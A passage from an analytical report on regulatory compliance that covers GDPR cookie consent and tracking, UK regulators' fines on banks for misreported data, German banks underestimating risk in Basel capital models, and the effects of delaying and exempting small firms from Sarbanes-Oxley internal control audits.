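| Use of all outside companies | Down 15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising companies | Down 24% | Down 6% |
| Concentration, all companies | Up 17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration, advertising companies | Up 25% | Up 6% |

The overall drop in the number of companies receiving a visitor's data lasted about seven months at most. Concentration rose because sites tended to drop smaller companies and keep Google and Facebook, which could already follow people across the most sites.

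Johnson and colleagues cannot say exactly why the numbers recovered. Sites had been adding outside companies for over a decade, and the law affected every comparable group of sites, so nobody knows how many companies they would have added in 2018 without it. If that growth would have continued, the numbers were still slightly lower after the recovery than they would have been without the law.

In *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) measured how many people an unnamed company could track. The company placed advertisements on many of the world's largest travel sites and used cookies to recognise visitors. The researchers compared its data from European countries with data from countries where the GDPR did not apply. After the GDPR's compliance deadline, the number of cookies the company saw in Europe fell by about 12.5%. The remaining visitors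 were 8% more trackable, meaning that the company saw a larger fraction of its identifiers more than once.

A 12.5% drop in identifiers does not mean that one person in eight refused cookies, because before the GDPR some people protected themselves by deleting their cookies and looked like someone new each time they came back. Suppose that 70 visitors keep their cookies and return, while two others delete theirs after each of five visits. The company sees 80 identifiers. If those two now refuse cookies, it sees 70, a drop of 12.5%, although under 3% of the people refused. The share of identifiers it can follow rises from 87.5% to 100%, although it knows no more about the 70 than before.

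That rise is 14%, larger than the 8% in the real data, so some of the people who refused had probably been trackable before and gained real privacy from this company. But advertisers bid more for the remaining visitors, and the fall in the company's advertising revenue was too small to distinguish from chance. Its predictions of who would buy did not get significantly worse either.

### What fines and complaints changed

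Defenders of the GDPR can reply that 2018 was too early to judge it. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020.

A little earlier, in October 2019, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a pre-ticked box does not give valid consent. The case concerned Planet49, a German company that had run an online prize draw. No before-and-after count of pre-ticked boxes isolates the judgment's effect. Reject buttons spread only slowly over the following months, but the case was not about them.

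On 31 December 2021 the French regulator, CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million. Both companies' cookie banners had a button for accepting cookies but no button on the same page for refusing them. In April 2022, Google announced a new banner for the whole of Europe.

Dimova and colleagues measured what other sites did by replaying archived copies of 11,364 sites from 30 European countries at 25 dates between September 2018 and September 2024. In France, they found 16% more sites offering a way to refuse in March 2022, and a further 22% by September. They saw no similar jump after CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in 2020, or after the grace period for following it ended in March 2021. This suggests that the fines persuaded site owners who had not acted on the guidance. One author works for CNIL, which has an interest in that conclusion.

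Across Europe, reject options were more strongly correlated with whether a country's regulator had published guidelines (0.62) than with how many cookie cases it had brought (0.42). Denmark, with guidelines and no recorded fines, had the highest rate of reject options in 2024, at 60.6%. Slovakia, with neither guidelines nor cases, reached 42.7%. Guidance may therefore matter more than the French episode implies, though countries whose regulators publish guidelines may also care more about privacy.

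Private complaints also led sites to fix their banners. In May 2021 the campaign group noyb wrote to or complained about 500 sites that used OneTrust's banners, and by August 42% had fixed the problems. Sites with their own banners improved at about the same time as sites that used a vendor's, so Dimova and colleagues conclude that site owners, rather than vendors, made most of the improvements.

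Among the sites that had a banner throughout the six years, the share with a reject option rose from 2.9% to 30.7%. The method missed roughly half of the banners found by hand, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. It also counted a reject option anywhere in the banner, which is a weaker test than the three that Nouwens and colleagues applied in 2019. Dimova and colleagues report that in a comparison of several countries, published in 2025 by Nouwens and other researchers, only 15% of banners met the minimum requirements. That is a small improvement on 11.8%, but the samples differ.

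### The proposal to replace the banner

The European Commission has proposed changes to the cookie rules in its Digital Omnibus package. Article 88b would have let people set their choice once in the browser, which would then signal it to every site. Dimova and colleagues favour the idea because it would leave site owners and vendors less room to design banners that steer people.

The Council, which represents the member states, removed the article on 18 June 2026 (Rijo, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*, 2026). The journalist Ingo Dachwitz attributes the removal to intensive lobbying (*Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, 2026).

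The Council agreed its full position on 21 October. According to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), a site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Sites would not need consent for cookies that limit how often a person sees an advertisement, or that measure advertisements chosen to match the page. None of this is law yet. In *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), KIberblick expects Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the Council and Parliament must negotiate. Until they finish, a site that drops its banner because it has heard that Europe is relaxing the cookie rules would be underestimating what the law requires.

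### Misreading or strategic reading

Whether a site's owner misread the law depends on the practice and on who was responsible. Pre-ticked boxes and consent by scrolling contradicted the GDPR's text or the official guidance, so anyone who thought them valid was misreading the law. Many small site owners probably made this mistake, because they had installed a product sold as a way to comply. Degeling and colleagues warned of a "false sense of compliance" among such sites.

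No reading of the law permits a site to record consent after a user has refused it. The advertising industry's own framework allowed vendors to record consent only after a clear action by the user. The 27 sites that did this either had faulty code or had an owner or vendor who ignored the rules.

The missing reject button is the most likely case of companies reading the rules in their own interest. Regulators disagreed about it for a time, and companies generally chose the design that produced more consent. Nearly all the doubtful readings of the cookie rules gave sites more data, whereas errors about reporting data breaches sometimes made more work for firms and sometimes less. Earlier research cited by Johnson and colleagues found that advertising prices fall by about half without cookies to identify the viewer.

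Many owners also seem to have known they were taking a risk. Three quarters of the drop in the number of outside companies on sites came within two days of the May 2018 deadline. Sites with few European visitors cut more than sites with many, and Johnson and colleagues suggest this may be because fines depend on worldwide revenue. Owners who had misunderstood the law would have had little reason to remove trackers on the day it took effect. The trackers returned during a year without fines, which looks more like a judgement about enforcement than a misunderstanding, although ordinary growth in the industry could explain part of the increase.

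On balance, strategic reading and plain non-compliance explain the conduct of large advertising companies and consent vendors better than confusion does. They had the lawyers to read the guidance and the most to gain from ignoring it. Misreading is more plausible among owners of small sites, though many of them never interpreted the rules at all. Nouwens and colleagues recommend that regulators act against the vendors, because correcting one vendor's settings could correct the banners of thousands of sites whose owners will never read the guidance.

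## Banking rules: misreported transactions and self-assessed risk

Small firms had the most trouble understanding the GDPR, and many owners of small websites never interpreted the cookie rules. Large banks have compliance departments, outside lawyers and big software budgets. If organisations misread rules only because they lack money or expertise, large banks should almost never misread them.

British regulators fined four large banks between 2019 and 2021 for sending them wrong information. The regulators traced most of the errors they explained to the software, data and spreadsheets the banks used to turn the rules into reports. They described few clear misreadings of the rules.

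| Bank | Fine | Period | What the bank got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | £27.6 million | Nov 2007 to May 2017 | 135.8 million transaction reports |
| Goldman Sachs | £34.3 million | Nov 2007 to March 2017 | 220.2 million transaction reports |
| Citigroup | £43.9 million | June 2014 to Dec 2018 | Returns on capital, leverage, liquidity and UK branches |
| Standard Chartered | £46.6 million | Oct 2017 to June 2019 | Daily figures on its supply of dollars |

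### Hundreds of millions of wrong reports

From November 2007 the EU directive MiFID required banks to report their trades in a wide range of securities and derivatives. Each report gives details such as the price, quantity, time and counterparty, and whether the bank was dealing for itself or as an agent. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices British markets, searches the reports for signs of insider dealing and market manipulation.

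UBS sent about 1.8 billion transaction reports in nine and a half years. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2019) to the bank, UBS failed to report 3.7 million trades, sent 83 million reports with mistakes, and sent 49 million that it should not have sent. Together, these errors are equivalent to about 7.5% of the reports it sent.

The FCA traced the problems to 42 errors, which lasted five years on average. It blamed faulty software and processes, poor control over changes to systems, and badly maintained reference data. It attributed none of the errors to a misunderstanding of the reporting rules. The largest error led UBS to report nearly 59 million trades between its own companies that had never happened, because its software relied on a wrong assumption about which UBS company had contracted with certain clients. (The 49 million includes only the reports of these trades sent by July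 2014, when UBS had begun to fix its systems.) In another, a booking system did not keep the time of trades, so UBS sent 31 million reports with the wrong time over eight years.

Goldman Sachs did worse than UBS, with errors affecting about 15% of its London company's reports, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2019). The FCA described each of the 11 largest errors separately, so they can be sorted by cause.

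| Cause, as far as the FCA gives one | Examples | Reports affected |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty data or software | Using an internal code for a trading partner that had an official one | About 57 million |
| Nobody checked the software against the rule, or the bank relied on an incomplete list | Merging several derivatives trades into one report; leaving out shares that were missing from an EU list | About 26 million |
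| Not clear | Naming a clearing house's owner instead of the clearing house; reporting trades as agent instead of principal | About 130 million |
| Smaller errors, not described | | 7.5 million |

The merged derivatives trades come closest to a misreading of the rule. The FCA found no sign that anyone had asked Goldman's reporting or compliance staff whether the software's method matched the rule. In effect, a programmer interpreted the rule for Goldman, much as a banner vendor interpreted the rules for website owners who installed its product.

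The unclear group is the largest, and some of it may be misreading. The FCA's guidance told firms to name the clearing house, but an employee could have named its owner because of a bad database entry or because they thought the owner was the right party. The FCA had little reason to find out which explanation was correct, since it only had to show that the reports were wrong and the controls weak. The true number of misreadings could therefore be a good deal higher than the few proven in the notices.

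There is little sign that the banks misread the rules strategically. The FCA concluded that neither bank had acted deliberately or recklessly, and that neither had made money from the errors. It also found no loss to consumers or investors, although the bad data could have hidden market abuse.

UBS's internal audits gave false assurance. In September 2008 its auditors rated the new reporting framework "satisfactory" and found it comprehensive and effective, although several errors had been occurring since November 2007. In October 2016, after a repair programme that cost about £39 million, its auditors rated the process "effective". Two months later UBS found an error that had affected nearly two million reports since 2007.

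The FCA also fined firms for over-reporting. To calculate fines for the period after March 2010, it counted £1.50 for each missing or inaccurate report and £1 for each unnecessary one, then took 20% of the total. When firms reported trivial data breaches under the GDPR, the ICO only told them that they had not needed to.

### Wrong figures about the banks themselves

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, relies on regular returns to judge whether a bank could survive a crisis. It had Citigroup appoint an outside reviewer, who examined the returns for the end of 2016 and made 106 findings. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2019) to Citigroup describes how the bank interpreted rules in much more detail than the FCA's notices do, but it does not give the total number of wrong returns.

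The most serious finding was that Citigroup's London trading company had understated its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Regulators compare this total with a bank's capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs its losses. The company had reported $103.8 billion, but the reviewer put the total at $119.2 billion, which lowered its main capital ratio from 11.8% to 10.3%.

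More than half of the $15.4 billion gap came from two disputed questions of interpretation. Citigroup had told the PRA about one, worth $6.1 billion, which the EU authorities clarified only later. The PRA accepted that Citigroup's approach to the other, worth $2 billion, was justifiable. Neither counts as a misreading, because the rules were unsettled at the time. Without these two items, the ratio would have fallen only to 11.0%.

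The PRA found one interpretation that official guidance contradicted. When working out when certain derivatives would end, Citigroup took account of dates on which the contract could, but did not have to, end. The European Banking Authority had published an answer telling banks not to do this. The PRA does not establish whether Citigroup's staff knew about that answer. If they did not, the interpretation was a misreading.

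Some of Citigroup's systems also still used British rules that EU law had replaced in January 2014. The bank's specialists presumably knew that the law had changed, but nobody had recently checked the formulas in those systems. An organisation can therefore understand a new rule and keep applying the old one for years.

Citigroup depended heavily on one employee in Budapest for its regulatory returns on liquidity (a bank's ability to meet withdrawals with cash and easily sold assets). This employee interpreted the rules, designed the spreadsheet tools and reviewed the data that colleagues in Mumbai prepared. No committee checked the interpretations. One of the spreadsheets contained basic errors, and the bank did not retest it because it expected to replace it soon. The replacement did not begin until October 2017, two years after the rule took effect.

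These errors made Citigroup's liquidity look much better than it was in some months of 2015 and 2016, and worse than it was at the end of 2016. The bank met its minimum requirements throughout.

In late 2017, the PRA worried that Standard Chartered might face large outflows of dollars. It asked that bank alone to hold enough to last 91 days if it lost access to most funding markets, and to report its position daily. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2021) to Standard Chartered describes five errors that the bank found between March 2018 and May 2019. The bank had understood what the PRA wanted, but its systems made mistakes, for example by counting clients' collateral without counting the duty to return it. Four of the five errors made its position look stronger than it was, by between $2.5 billion and $10 billion. The corrected figures fell short of 91 days on about 40 of 413 days, and on four occasions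 the bank could have lasted fewer than ten days.

Standard Chartered was also slow to report the fourth error. Its staff spotted it on 28 November 2018 and confirmed it in mid-February, but told the PRA only on 1 April. In between, people who knew about the error attended fortnightly meetings with the PRA about liquidity, and it did not occur to them to mention it. The bank was still completing a wider review and had no written policy on when to report an error. The PRA's rules required banks to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know. The staff may have misread this as allowing them to wait until they had the full picture, or they may not have thought about the rule at all.

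### When money could not buy the staff

Compliance work crowds out other work only when both need something that money can't quickly supply, and two of the notices document a shortage of qualified staff. Goldman found that few people at the bank or in the industry knew enough to build its new controls and fix the errors, and it revised its timetable in 2011 and 2012 partly for that reason. At Standard Chartered, two of the roughly six people in the London team responsible for liquidity reports left in mid-2018. Managers approved replacements, and the team held many interviews and made job offers, but by June 2019 it had not found a qualified outsider.

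Standard Chartered filled the gap with people from its treasury department, which manages the bank's supply of cash. Crowding out would move staff in this way, from managing a risk to reporting on it. But the PRA does not record whether any treasury work went undone, so this is only a hint.

In the terms of the multitask model, doing one kind of work also made the other easier. Treasury staff found two of the errors while comparing the reported figures with an internal measure of liquidity that the bank was introducing.

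### How a bank's own estimate sets its capital

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets standards for bank capital that its members turn into law. Its 1988 agreement, Basel I, sorted assets into a few groups with fixed risk weights between 0% and 100%, and required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of the weighted total. Every ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, so critics soon objected that a bank could lend to riskier companies at higher interest without holding any more capital.

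Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks calculate risk weights with their own models if their supervisor approved. The main input is the bank's estimate of the probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to repay within a year. An official formula converts this estimate into a risk weight.

Suppose two banks each lend €10 million, without collateral, to the same company. Bank A estimates a 1% chance of default and Bank B estimates 0.5%.

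| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default | 1% | 0.5% |
| Risk weight from the formula | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| Risk-weighted value of the loan | €9.23 million | €6.96 million |
| Capital required at 8% | €739,000 | €557,000 |

(The figures use Basel II's standard assumptions that a bank loses 45% of such a loan in a default and that the loan lasts two and a half years. They leave out a general 6% uplift.)

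With a fixed weight of 100%, each bank would need €800,000. The models reduce this requirement for both banks, but by much more for Bank B. The same company owes both loans, so they carry the same risk, and at least one of the estimates must be wrong. If Bank A is right, Bank B holds €182,000 too little capital.

The saving is smaller when the initial estimate is higher. Cutting it from 2% to 1.5%, also half a percentage point, would save only about €74,000. A bank therefore saves the most capital by underestimating the risk of companies that already look safe.

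### German banks underestimated risk where it saved them capital

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested whether banks did this, using data on the large company loans of 1,603 German banks. Only 45 of the banks, mostly the biggest, adopted models, but they accounted for about half of the loans.

German supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, over several years. During the changeover, a bank estimated the chance of default for all these loans, but its estimates determined the capital it needed for only some of them. The old fixed weights still applied to the rest, which gave the researchers a comparison group.

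| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008 to 2012 | Average estimated chance of default | Share that defaulted each year |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate did not affect capital | 2.6% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Estimate set the capital | 1.8% | 2.1% to 3.0% |

The banks' estimates of default risk were about right, or slightly too cautious, when they did not determine capital, but too low in every year when they did. Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same company in the same year and found that those used to set capital were 22% to 29% lower. They calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%, if the rules had used actual default rates.

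The gap is hard to attribute to the 2008 financial crisis taking honest modellers by surprise, because it persisted through the recovery and a surprise would have affected both groups of loans. The underestimates were also largest where they saved the most, at banks with little spare capital and on loans to companies with a low estimated risk.

Interest rates suggest the banks knew that the loans they reported as safer were not. They charged an average of 8.8% on those loans and 7.9% on the others. This is weaker evidence than a written admission. The researchers had to work out the rates from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for only some of the loans, and interest rates reflect more than the risk of default.

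Risk estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system, so the banks do not seem to have simply rewritten their numbers. But the underestimate was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and one point in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. One possible explanation is that bank staff stopped recording bad news that did not appear in a company's accounts.

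In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (2014), Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche found a similar pattern among 115 banks in 21 countries. Risk-weighted assets fell relative to total assets once a supervisor had approved a bank's models. The fall was larger at banks with little capital and where supervision was weak.

The banks did not misread the rules. They knew that the rules required an accurate estimate, and supervisors had examined the models. Behn and colleagues stress that they are not describing fraud. The banks' behaviour resembles strategic reading, except that they used their discretion in estimating a number rather than in interpreting a text.

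The reform led banks that adopted models to increase lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. Large banks therefore grew at the expense of small ones, with less capital behind their loans than regulators had intended. The study did not weigh these effects against the benefits of the extra credit.

### The case for simple rules

In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued that regulators should use simple rules for a complicated financial system. Their analogy was that a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. Basel I was 30 pages long, Basel II 347, and Basel III, agreed after the financial crisis, 616. They estimated that the number of calculations a large bank needed to work out its capital ratio had risen from a handful to more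 than 200 million.

They argued that complicated models do badly when there is little data, because the models fit accidents of the past that will not recur. Banking crises are rare, so data on them is always limited. To test the argument, they compared the risk-weighted capital ratios of about 100 large banks at the end of 2006 with the same banks' leverage ratios, which divide capital by total assets without any weights. The leverage ratio was better at separating the banks that failed in the crisis from those that survived.

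The main objection to simple ratios is that banks can game them too. A 3% minimum leverage ratio would require €300,000 of capital for any €10 million loan, however risky, so a bank short of capital would do better to make the riskier loan at a higher interest rate. This was the complaint against Basel I. Banks can also shrink their balance sheets temporarily for the day they report. In 2008, Lehman Brothers used a transaction called Repo 105 to take about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter, which made its leverage look lower.

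The German results raise a further doubt about the test, because the banks' estimates were accurate only as long as no capital requirement depended on them. In 2006 few countries enforced a leverage ratio, so banks had less reason to distort it. It may predict failure less well now that regulators enforce one. Basel III uses both risk-weighted requirements and a leverage ratio, so a bank that manipulates its risk weights still has to meet the leverage ratio.

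### Measuring how complicated a rule is

Page counts are a crude measure of complexity, because a long rule may apply the same simple step to a hundred kinds of asset, while a short one may depend on a phrase such as "appropriate to the risk" that takes an expert to apply. In *Measuring Regulatory Complexity* (2020), Jean-Edouard Colliard and Co-Pierre Georg treat a regulation like a computer program that takes in a bank's balance sheet and returns a capital requirement. They count its operations, such as "multiply" or "if it exceeds", and the things it operates on, such as loans and thresholds.

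To check whether such counts mean anything, the researchers had people apply invented capital rules to an imaginary bank's balance sheet, and recorded wrong answers and the time taken. The researchers single out two measures that capture complexity beyond a text's length.

Experiments like these can show how easily a careful reader gets a rule wrong. They are less informative about the failures at UBS and Goldman, where most of the explained errors came from software and data, or about the German banks, whose low estimates do not look accidental.

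### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee kept the models but agreed in December 2017 to limit how much they could reduce a bank's required capital. Under its "output floor", a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If all of Bank B's loans were like the one in the example, the floor would raise the weight from 69.6% to 72.5% and the capital for each loan from €557,000 to €580,000, closing only €23,000 of the €182,000 gap. The floor has a larger effect when a bank's estimate is extreme. A bank that put the chance of default at 0.25% would need only €396,000 per loan without it.

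The EU is phasing in the floor, which began at 50% in January 2025, is 55% in 2026, and will rise by five points a year to 70% in 2029 and then to 72.5% in 2030. The UK has postponed its version, which is due to start in January 2027 and reach the full 72.5% in 2030.

The EU also added a concession for loans to companies without a credit rating, which includes most European companies. Until the end of 2032, a bank may count such a loan at 65% instead of 100% when it calculates the floor, if it estimates the company's chance of default at no more than 0.5%. Only Bank B qualifies. Its floor in 2030 would be 72.5% of 65%, or about 47%, well below the 69.6% that its model already gives. The concession therefore depends on the bank's own risk estimate, whose effect the floor is meant to limit.

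## The Sarbanes-Oxley Act: what repeated delay and exemption did to internal controls

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act relied on outside auditors to check what companies reported about themselves, whereas the capital rules relied on banks' own estimates. The US Congress passed the Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Larger companies had to comply from 2004. Small companies received repeated postponements until Congress exempted them from the auditor's check, so researchers could compare the two groups and measure the benefits and harms of the delay.

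Section 404 of the Act concerns internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as having one employee approve a payment and another record it. Part (a) requires managers to assess every year whether these controls work and publish their conclusion. Part (b) requires the company's outside auditor to test the controls and report on the managers' assessment. The most serious flaw either can report is a "material weakness", which leaves a reasonable chance that a significant error in the accounts will go unnoticed.

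### Six start dates for small companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first proposed a single start date for all American public companies. Small companies objected, and the SEC gave more time to those with a "public float" under $75 million. Public float is the market value of a company's shares, excluding those held by directors, controlling shareholders and other insiders. Companies above that threshold began to comply with both parts for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) lists the dates for the rest.

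| SEC decision | Small companies to start with financial years ending on or after |
|---|---|
| First proposal | 15 September 2003 |
| May 2003 | 15 April 2005 |
| February 2004 | 15 July 2005 |
| March 2005 | 15 July 2006 |
| September 2005 | 15 July 2007 |
| August 2006 | 15 December 2007, for part (a) only |

Small companies began to assess their own controls in December 2007. The audit was due to follow a year later, but the SEC kept postponing it until 2009. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which permanently exempted companies with a float under $75 million from the audit requirement in part (b).

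One reason for the early delays was that the Act required managers to assess their controls, but nobody had explained how. In March 2004 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors, published a standard for testing controls, and managers followed it because they had no other guide. Managers who copied auditors' procedures may well have done more than the law required, though this was not clearly a misreading, since no guidance yet contradicted it.

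The board replaced that standard in 2007, and the SEC published guidance for managers. Costs then fell significantly, according to a 2011 SEC staff study summarised in the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). Small companies therefore benefited from waiting, because they started under clearer rules and avoided the first rush, when companies competed for the few auditors who knew the new requirements and fees rose.

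The postponements also led companies to expect more of them. Gao and colleagues think the first extension raised hopes of a full exemption, and small companies were eventually exempted from the audit. A small company that hired auditors early to meet the 2005 date had paid to prepare for an audit the law never required it to have.

### Staying under $75 million

A company with a float of $70 million had a reason to stay below the threshold. Gao and colleagues, in a paper whose final version appeared in 2009, tested whether such companies limited their growth. They compared companies worth up to $150 million before the Act and from June 2003 to December 2005. Companies already above the threshold served as the comparison group. The threshold mattered little to them because they could escape the requirements only if both their float and their revenue fell below $25 million for two years running.

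After the Act, a company under the threshold was 8.5 percentage points more likely to still be under it a year later than expected from the comparison. Some of the ways companies stayed under it were costly. Those closest to the threshold, with a float of at least $45 million, cut investment by 3.3% of their total assets relative to smaller companies. They were also more likely to pay out cash to shareholders, and they reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4%.

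Other ways of staying below the threshold cost little. The SEC measured float on one day a year, the last trading day of the second financial quarter. A company with ten million outside shares would cross the $75 million threshold if they closed at $7.60 that day, but not at $7.40. In that quarter, the share of bad news in small companies' announcements was about 29 percentage points higher than the comparison would predict. These companies were also less likely to report a rise in earnings, and their earnings then rebounded unusually strongly in the next quarter. The finding about bad news rests on only 175 company-quarters and the one about earnings is statistically weak, but the rebound is consistent with managers having moved profits into the next quarter.

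These companies understood exactly where the rule began and changed their behaviour to stay outside it, so they did not misread it. Their response does not count as crowding out either, because they gave up investment, and the study did not measure whether they did less work on their controls. The effect on the whole market was modest, with only slight clustering of companies below $75 million in the years to 2009 and hardly any from 2010 to 2015.

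### What the audit cost and what it found

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used the same threshold to compare companies subject to section 404 with those that could wait to comply. Companies subject to the rule reported their earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended, but the rule also imposed costs and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. According to Gao and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper found that audit fees doubled at small companies in their first year under the rule.

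Much of the cost is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces official figures for 2004. Among companies worth less than $75 million, the median audit fee was 1.14% of revenue for those that filed a report on their controls and 0.79% for those that did not. Among companies worth over $1 billion, the medians were 0.13% and 0.07%. *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?* (Dey and Sullivan, 2012) looked at fees again and found that the new standard of 2007 had not removed the difference.

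Section 404 was expensive, but that doesn't make it the box-ticking exercise critics called it, because an expensive check may still find serious faults. The SEC staff study of 2011 found that when auditors tested controls, companies generally disclosed weaknesses that their managers had not disclosed before. In a survey from 2008 and 2009 that the SEC also cites, corporate insiders judged that the benefits of the audit exceeded its costs, especially once they had some experience of it. They had little reason to overstate the benefits, because their employers were paying for the audits.

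Managers' own assessments also seem to have been useful. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* compares small companies with slightly larger ones that were already complying with both parts. Once part (a) applied to the small companies, the likelihood of a material misstatement in their accounts fell significantly more than it did at the larger ones. If part (a) caused the improvement, delaying it from 2005 to the end of 2007 allowed errors it would have prevented. Other changes in those years may explain some of the improvement.

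The best evidence for the critics comes from a later exemption. The SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) released companies from the audit if they had annual revenue under $100 million and a float under $700 million. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*, compared these companies with others just over the revenue limit. They found no increase in reported weaknesses or misstatements, and few newly exempt companies chose to keep the audit.

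The number of reported weaknesses is hard to interpret, because a company without the audit may develop more weaknesses but discover fewer of them, and the two effects could cancel out. The result on misstatements is more persuasive, although accounting errors can take years to come to light. These companies had also been through the audit recently, and good procedures don't disappear as soon as the auditor stops testing them. The findings suggest that a company can drop the audit without much immediate harm, but they are weaker evidence about companies that never had one.

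### Fees saved against weaknesses left alone

In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) tried to estimate both the benefits and the costs in dollars for 2007 to 2014.

| Effect of exempting small companies | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million |
| Lower operating performance, because companies did not fix weaknesses | $719 million |
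| Fall in market value that came late, because companies did not disclose weaknesses | $935 million |

The savings estimate comes from comparing how fast audit fees grew at exempt and non-exempt companies between 2003 and 2014, according to the legal blog Free Writings (2018). If two similar companies each paid $400,000 a year at the start, and the exempt one later paid $500,000 while the other paid $600,000, the method would count the $100,000 annual difference as savings from the exemption.

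The losses are harder to estimate, because a company that fails to report a weakness doesn't appear on any list. The researchers had to infer which exempt companies were probably wrong to claim that their controls were sound, then estimate how much better those companies would have performed if they had found and fixed the problem.

The $935 million measures how much too high share prices stayed while the weaknesses were hidden. It should not be added to the $719 million, because investors who bought during that time overpaid but those who sold to them gained. The more useful comparison is between the $719 million estimated loss and the $388 million in savings, though it depends on assumptions. The two would be equal if something other than weak controls caused 46% of the loss. They would also be equal if companies spent 85 cents on their own staff and consultants for every dollar of extra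 audit fees, since the savings count only the fees.

On these figures, exemption left the companies' own shareholders worse off, yet hardly any exempt company has the audit voluntarily. The SEC puts the share at up to 7% between 2005 and 2011 and at less than 6% in 2024. It thinks managers are usually best placed to weigh the costs and benefits for their company, which would suggest that Ge and colleagues overestimate the loss. But managers may also prefer to avoid scrutiny. Gao and colleagues note that good controls can reduce the private advantages managers get from running a company, and they could not tell whether companies stayed small to protect those advantages or because managers judged it best for the company.

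If managers do hide weaknesses, an annual report that declares the controls effective gives investors false assurance. As a modest remedy, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended in *Internal Controls* (2013) that the SEC consider requiring companies to state whether an auditor had tested their controls.

### From $75 million to a proposed $2 billion

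Congress and the SEC have widened the exemption from the audit of internal controls several times. In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC added companies with low revenue. On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to require the audit only from companies that have a float of at least $2 billion and have filed reports for at least five years. According to the SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), 80.8% of public companies would then be exempt. The rule was still a proposal at the end of October.

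The change would newly exempt 1,596 companies, about 60% of those that must now have the audit. The SEC estimated in 2019 that the audit cost a company $210,000 a year, so the exemption would save about $335 million a year in total. The saving could be higher, because these companies are larger than those the estimate was based on. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that section 404 costs larger companies more in dollars but smaller companies more relative to their size.

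The SEC accepts that dropping the audit would probably make some companies' accounts less reliable. It argues that lower costs would encourage more companies to list their shares, and that companies of this size already face scrutiny from analysts, journalists and large investors. It would also measure float as an average over ten trading days and change a company's status only after two years on the other side of the threshold. A company could not then gain the exemption through a one-day fall in its share price, though the SEC concedes that companies might cluster below $2 billion.

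In a comment letter, the law professor George Georgiev (2026) questions whether the SEC has the power to do this. Congress exempted companies that fall outside two categories, "accelerated" and "large accelerated" filers, and left the SEC to define those categories. The proposal abolishes one category and shrinks the other, so it would release most public companies from a duty that Congress imposed on public companies in general. He also objects that Congress meant the 2012 relief for new companies to be temporary, but the proposal would make it permanent for any company that stays below the new limit.

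### What carries over to other postponed duties

The effect of delay on companies' expectations is the part of this history most likely to recur elsewhere. Each time the SEC moved the date, it rewarded companies for waiting instead of preparing. A regulator can limit this damage by tying a delay to something specific, such as missing guidance, and keeping to the new date once the guidance exists. The SEC had its guidance in 2007 but still postponed the audit until Congress abolished it for small companies.

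Companies are less likely to try to stay small again, because that depended on a threshold they could choose not to cross. A law that postpones a duty for everyone until a fixed date gives them no reason to limit their growth.

A delay to AI regulation is also much harder to evaluate. Section 404 applied to some companies but not to others of similar size, which let researchers compare them, and accounting errors eventually surface when a company corrects its accounts. If a legislature postpones a duty for every firm at once, as the EU did in 2026 for high-risk AI systems, researchers have no comparison group within the same market. Many of the harms the duty is meant to prevent, such as a recruitment tool unfairly rejecting an applicant, may never come to light. Even with the advantages of section 404, researchers have not settled whether the Act as a whole was worth its cost. *SOX after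 Ten Years*, a review of the research, concludes that the quality of financial reporting appears to have risen, but that the evidence that the Act caused this is weak.

The exempt companies were also a small part of the market by value. In 2024 the SEC's smallest category contained about half of all public companies but only 1.2% of total public float, so even widespread errors in their accounts would have put little of investors' money at risk. A long delay was therefore fairly safe, but it would not be for a duty that falls mainly on the firms able to do the most damage.

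## Safety paperwork and safety inspections: the Nimrod aircraft and California workplaces

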